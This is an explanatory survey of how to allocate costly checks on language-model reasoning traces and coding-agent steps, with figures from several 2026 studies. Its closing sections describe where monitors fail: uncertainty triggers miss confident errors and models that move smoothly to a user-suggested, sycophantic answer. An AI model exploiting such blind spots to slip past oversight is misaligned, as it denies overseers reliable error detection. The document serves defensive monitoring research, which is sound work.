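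The amount of computation a monitor needs depends on how it reads the trace. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) runs alongside the model and judges each new step together with all the earlier ones. Over 40 steps of equal length, it processes 820 steps' worth of text instead of 40, unless it stores its earlier computation. A probe avoids this rereading because it uses activations the model has already computed. Jiang and colleagues' activation monitor took 3.2 milliseconds, while the model took 25.5 milliseconds to produce a single token.

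The *Beyond Content Safety* monitor halts the model as soon as it flags a step. If it correctly flagged the miscount in the first fence trace, it would stop the model before the model could correct itself. Waiting a few steps would let the model reach the right answer there, but the same delay could be disastrous if the next step deletes a database.

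## Which steps to check when checking is costly

A developer who can afford to check only some steps of a trace has to choose which ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the step contains an uncaught error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it at that point, and c is the cost of the check. False alarms add (1 − p) × f × H to the cost, where f is the share of sound steps that the check wrongly flags and H is the harm each false alarm does.

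The step most likely to contain an error may therefore be a poor one to check. Suppose an agent is removing duplicates from a customer database, and each check costs £1.

| Step | Chance of an error (p) | Chance of catching it (d) | Loss avoided (L) | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the work | 20% | 25% | £10 | £0.50 |
| Writes a query to find duplicates | 5% | 80% | £20 | £0.80 |
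| Deletes the records | 2% | 90% | £200 | £3.60 |

Suppose an agent's plan is ten times as likely to be wrong as its decision to delete something. Only the deletion is worth checking, because it may be impossible to undo. A flawed plan can look reasonable until the agent tries to carry it out, and the agent will often notice the flaw then anyway.

The same trade-off applies when choosing whether to check an error's origin or its exposure point. The error is easier to catch at the exposure point, but by then the model has built more on it, so catching it saves less.

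### Searching 100 steps for one error

Knowing where errors tend to fall can save a lot of reading. Suppose a 100-step trace contains one error, and a checker reads from the start until it finds it. If the error is equally likely to be at any step, this takes (100 + 1) / 2 = 50.5 checks on average. If 85% of errors fall in the first 30 steps, as Zhu and colleagues found for failure onsets, and errors are evenly spread within each stretch, the average is

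0.85 × 15.5 + 0.15 × 65.5 = 23.0

The same knowledge helps much less with bisection, where each check shows which side of a cut the error is on. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so the average number of checks can't be lower than the entropy of the error's position, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

| Position of the error | Reading in order | Lower bound for bisection |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at every step | 50.5 checks | 6.6 checks |
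| 85% in the first 30 steps | 23.0 checks | 5.7 checks |

These figures apply when there is exactly one error, the checker never misses it or raises a false alarm, and every check takes the same amount of work. In practice, a checker often has to read the earlier steps to judge a later one, so skipping ahead saves less work than it would if each step could be checked alone. Bisection also fails when the model can recover from its error. Each cut may need several rollouts, so six cuts could take more work than 23 checks of single steps.

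A wrong guess about where errors occur adds many checks. If 85% of errors were in the last 30 steps instead, reading from the start would take 78 checks. The first errors in Dixit and colleagues' fully trained Falcon model tended to come late, so reading its steps in order would take longer than checking them in random order.

The best order also changes when a check can miss the error. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes the general problem of finding an object hidden in one of several boxes when a search of the right box can fail. The best box to search next is the one with the highest p × d / t, where p is the probability that the object is in that box, updated after every failed search, d is the probability that a search finds it if it is there, and t is the time a search takes. If each check catches the error 80% of the time and all positions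 are equally likely, finding the error among 100 steps takes an average of 75.5 checks, compared with 50.5 if checks never miss.

If 85% of errors fall in the first 30 steps and a first reading of those steps finds nothing, there is still a 53% chance that the error is there. The checker should reread them before starting on the other 70. This works only if the second reading has an independent chance of finding the error. A model that misses an error because it shares the misconception behind it will probably miss it again.

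### Branching where the model is uncertain

The GUARD method of Zhu and colleagues works in four steps:

1. At the start of each new step, GUARD compares the entropy of the next token with the entropies of the earlier tokens in the trace. It intervenes if the new value is above their 90th percentile.
2. The model writes three continuations of up to 200 tokens each. One continues normally, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:".
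3. GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the other two.
4. Once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token budget, GUARD stops branching. If the model then starts to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy on eight math, science and programming benchmarks, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The 1.5B and 7B models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

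| Method | 1.5B | 7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.2% (6,600) | 51.3% (6,000) | 61.8% (6,600) |
| Majority vote of four attempts | 42.6% (24,400) | 53.4% (21,800) | 63.1% (21,800) |
| Reflexion | 43.8% (9,800) | 58.2% (8,600) | 68.9% (9,300) |
| GUARD | 45.0% (7,300) | 59.8% (6,700) | 71.3% (7,500) |

Reflexion has the model criticise and revise its own answer. In this comparison, the model did so only when its answer didn't match the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have. GUARD did better without using the answer key.

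Much of GUARD's gain may come from late stopping rather than branching. Without late stopping, the 7B model's accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the model alone. A trace that reaches the token limit without an answer counts as wrong, so stopping earlier can save a correct solution that the model was still rechecking. Zhu and colleagues did not test late stopping on its own, so it is unclear how much branching adds to it. Their default settings were also the best of those they tried on the same eight benchmarks, which may inflate the results.

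GUARD branches at entropy spikes without testing whether the step is right. In one physics problem, the 7B model correctly calculates that a hydrogen atom falling from energy level 100 to level 99 emits radiation with a wavelength of 4.49 cm. The entropy spike that triggers branching comes after this correct result, so here it marks uncertainty rather than an error. Without GUARD, the model keeps looking for a mistake because the wavelength is so long. With GUARD, the branch that begins with "Wait," leads to a rough estimate that confirms the answer.

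### Confident errors

Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that entropy rises around natural errors, but this rise doesn't appear in every test. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems and looked for uncertainty in what four small models wrote next. Entropy and similar measures separated corrupted from clean traces poorly, with an AUC below 0.70. For Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on, the AUC was 0.31, so the corrupted traces tended to show less uncertainty than the clean ones.

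Probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. A detector like this finds errors but doesn't identify which ones are worth correcting, so it helps to estimate p in the rule but not L.

Planted errors may produce less uncertainty than natural ones because the model only reads the wrong number instead of choosing it. That could explain the difference between this result and the spikes in natural traces.

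A trace can also look confident overall despite containing a spike in uncertainty. *ThinkRouter* (2026) found that traces with wrong answers usually had a smaller share of low-confidence tokens than traces with right ones. A model might hesitate at the error and then continue confidently for thousands of tokens. A trigger based on a sudden rise in uncertainty could catch the error, but one based on the trace's average confidence would rate the wrong answer as more reliable than a right one.

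Token confidence also predicts correctness less well at later steps, according to *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026). The paper instead measures uncertainty about the final answer after each step. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high when this uncertainty fell steadily as when it didn't. The total size of the fall was almost unrelated to correctness.

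### Rationing verifier calls

Uncertainty can also determine how many alternatives to check at a step. Qu (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, using Llama 3.2 1B on 500 competition problems. At each step, the model proposes several moves in a fixed format. A program rejects any that it can't parse or that contradict known facts, and a learned score ranks the rest. The spread of these scores determines how many moves go to the verifier, a process reward model.

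| Version | Average verifier calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every move | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Reject impossible moves first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank moves and verify a fixed number | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number verified | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial solutions at each stage, reached 51.8% with 64 calls. The full method therefore used 30% fewer calls, although Qu reports a 44% reduction in the abstract. Its 3.4-point gain over beam search amounts to 17 problems, and Qu doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

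It is also unclear whether the method spends more calls on uncertain decisions. Qu wants to verify more moves when the candidates' scores are close, but the formula gives a higher number when the scores are further apart. The benefit may still come from varying the number of calls.

### Checking a coding agent as it finishes

Checking at fixed positions can be useful when they mark a stage of the work instead of a step number. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a coding agent, MiniMax-M2.7, using the 500 software tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. In the pilot, the agent proposed five possible actions at each chosen step, compared them and selected one. Another model sorted the steps into phases, including closeout, where the agent declares the task complete or wraps up after concluding that no more work is needed.

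| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks resolved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the problem | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closeout | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The pilot doesn't show that closeout checks resolve more tasks than the other options. Closeout checks beat checking every step by 0.6 points, or three tasks, while the agent without checks varied by about 1.4 points between runs. Every row except the first reports a single run. The difference in cost is much clearer, although the figures exclude the cost of sorting steps into phases.

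An agent can fail after it has solved the problem. In one task, an agent made four attempts to repair a program that reads units of measurement. It found a working fix every time and confirmed it with tests, but two attempts failed because it then left a required file out of the final version. A checker that looked only at the early steps would have found nothing wrong, but it could have caught the omission by comparing the submitted files with the tested ones at the end.

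Zou and colleagues define the expected gain from checking step t as

Δₜ = E[max Q(hₜ, a)] − E[Q(hₜ, a)]

Q(hₜ, a) is the chance that the agent will complete the task if it takes action a after the history hₜ. The first term uses the best of the sampled actions, and the second uses a single action. If every possible action has a 50% chance of success, checking doesn't help, even though the agent fails half the time. If half the actions have a 90% chance and the other half 60%, choosing the best of five samples raises the average chance of success from 75% to 89%.

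The full system replaces the phase labels with a small trained verifier, based on Qwen3.5-4B, that scores every action the agent proposes. If the score is below a threshold, the agent generates alternatives and the verifier picks one. The table gives the share of tasks resolved, the spread between runs and the relative cost (in brackets).

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
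| No checks | 75.5% ± 1.4 (1.00) | 72.6% ± 0.5 (1.00) |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.3% ± 1.9 (3.35) | 72.7% ± 0.9 (3.99) |
| Agent's own model picks from three full attempts | 75.9% ± 0.9 (3.50) | 74.3% ± 0.6 (4.19) |
| Trained verifier checks under 4% of steps | 77.2% ± 0.9 (1.09) | 74.3% ± 1.0 (1.13) |

The trained verifier gained about 1.7 points with both MiniMax and DeepSeek. If every figure averages three runs, as the MiniMax baseline does, the gain is 1.8 standard errors for MiniMax and 2.5 for DeepSeek. Neither result is conclusive with so few runs, but the similar gains make chance a less likely explanation. DeepSeek is the cleaner test because Zou and colleagues chose the MiniMax thresholds on 202 tasks from the same benchmark and trained the verifier partly on MiniMax's actions. The cost figures leave out the small verifier, although it scores every step.

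More checking sometimes made the results worse. The agent resolved 72.3% of the 202 tasks when one version of the verifier triggered comparisons at 0.5% of steps, 67.2% when it triggered them at every step, and 68.5% without any checks. A verifier that often prefers a worse action can do harm each time it intervenes, so the rule must account for that harm as well as computing time.

### Checking only the finished answer

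The simplest policy is to wait for an answer and then decide whether to check it. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens to solve each problem. In a second call, the same model had to make at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and change the answer only if a check failed. A small classifier chose which answers to check. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

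| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.0% (4,313) | 93.4% (1,180) | 76.5% (2,234) |
| Check every answer | 75.5% (8,125) | 93.4% (2,932) | 72.3% (4,794) |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% (7,104) | 94.5% (1,335) | Not reported |
| Allow 8,192 tokens at the start | 76.0% (5,124) | 94.5% (1,157) | Not reported |

Selective checking was slightly more accurate than checking everything. On MATH500, it also reduced the share of questions where a right answer became wrong, from 2.2% to 1.0%. But allowing a longer first attempt worked about as well and used fewer tokens.

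The main reason is that many first attempts were unfinished. On MATH500, 45% of them ran out of tokens. On GSM8K, only 38 of 1,319 did, and checking raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%. Among the completed attempts, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. The classifier therefore had an easy signal to learn. A simple version was nearly as accurate using features such as token count and whether the attempt had finished. These results show that the classifier can recognise unfinished work, but they are weak evidence that it can recognise mistakes.

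On CommonsenseQA, checking every answer turned 5.9% of answers from right to wrong and corrected only about 1.8%. Common-sense answers often can't be checked by substitution, so the second call lets the model change its answer without much new evidence. Dip and colleagues also found cases where the model made the same mistake in both calls, which further checking by the same model would be unlikely to catch.

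### Choosing checks for errors and motivated deviations

| Checking policy | Honest errors | Motivated deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | Works where errors cluster or an action is hard to undo | Early checks miss biases that grow late |
| Uncertainty trigger | Finds hesitation but can miss confident mistakes | Can miss a model that moves smoothly to the favoured answer |
| End only | Can use the whole trace, but the model may repeat its mistake | Can repeat the bias if the cue is still in the prompt |

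For honest errors, it is sensible to start by giving the model enough room to finish and checking actions that are hard to undo. An uncertainty trigger can then select which remaining steps to check, if it has been useful for that model and task. Always checking the early steps makes sense only for a model whose errors cluster there.

None of these studies measured entropy at a sycophantic turn, so the case against using uncertainty to trigger checks for motivated deviations is indirect. Cues seem able to reduce visible doubt, since a hint made "Wait" less common in Macar and colleagues' experiment and some of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models were confident in the cued answer from the start. But the Qwen3-4B trace that repeatedly switched between the model's own answer and a professor's would probably show several entropy spikes.

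Even when uncertainty triggers a correction, the correction can favour the biased answer. If a user's suggestion makes the model more confident in one continuation than in the others, GUARD will select that continuation because it keeps the lowest-entropy branch. A checker would need to judge the branches without seeing the suggestion.

When a prompt contains a suggested answer, running it again without the suggestion may be a better use of the budget than checking steps. If one prompt in ten contains a suggestion, repeating only those prompts increases the number of runs by 10%. Two runs can differ by chance, and the suggestion may be right, so a different answer should be checked further rather than automatically corrected.

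Some biases can't be found by removing a cue or looking for uncertainty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests using some checks on items chosen at random from the complete list, so that a fault anywhere in the list has a known chance of being found. This can take many checks. If one of 100 requirements is wrong and a person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, it takes more than 300 random checks to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%. Checking the whole list twice takes 200 checks and reduces that chance to 1%, if the person's mistakes on the two passes are independent.
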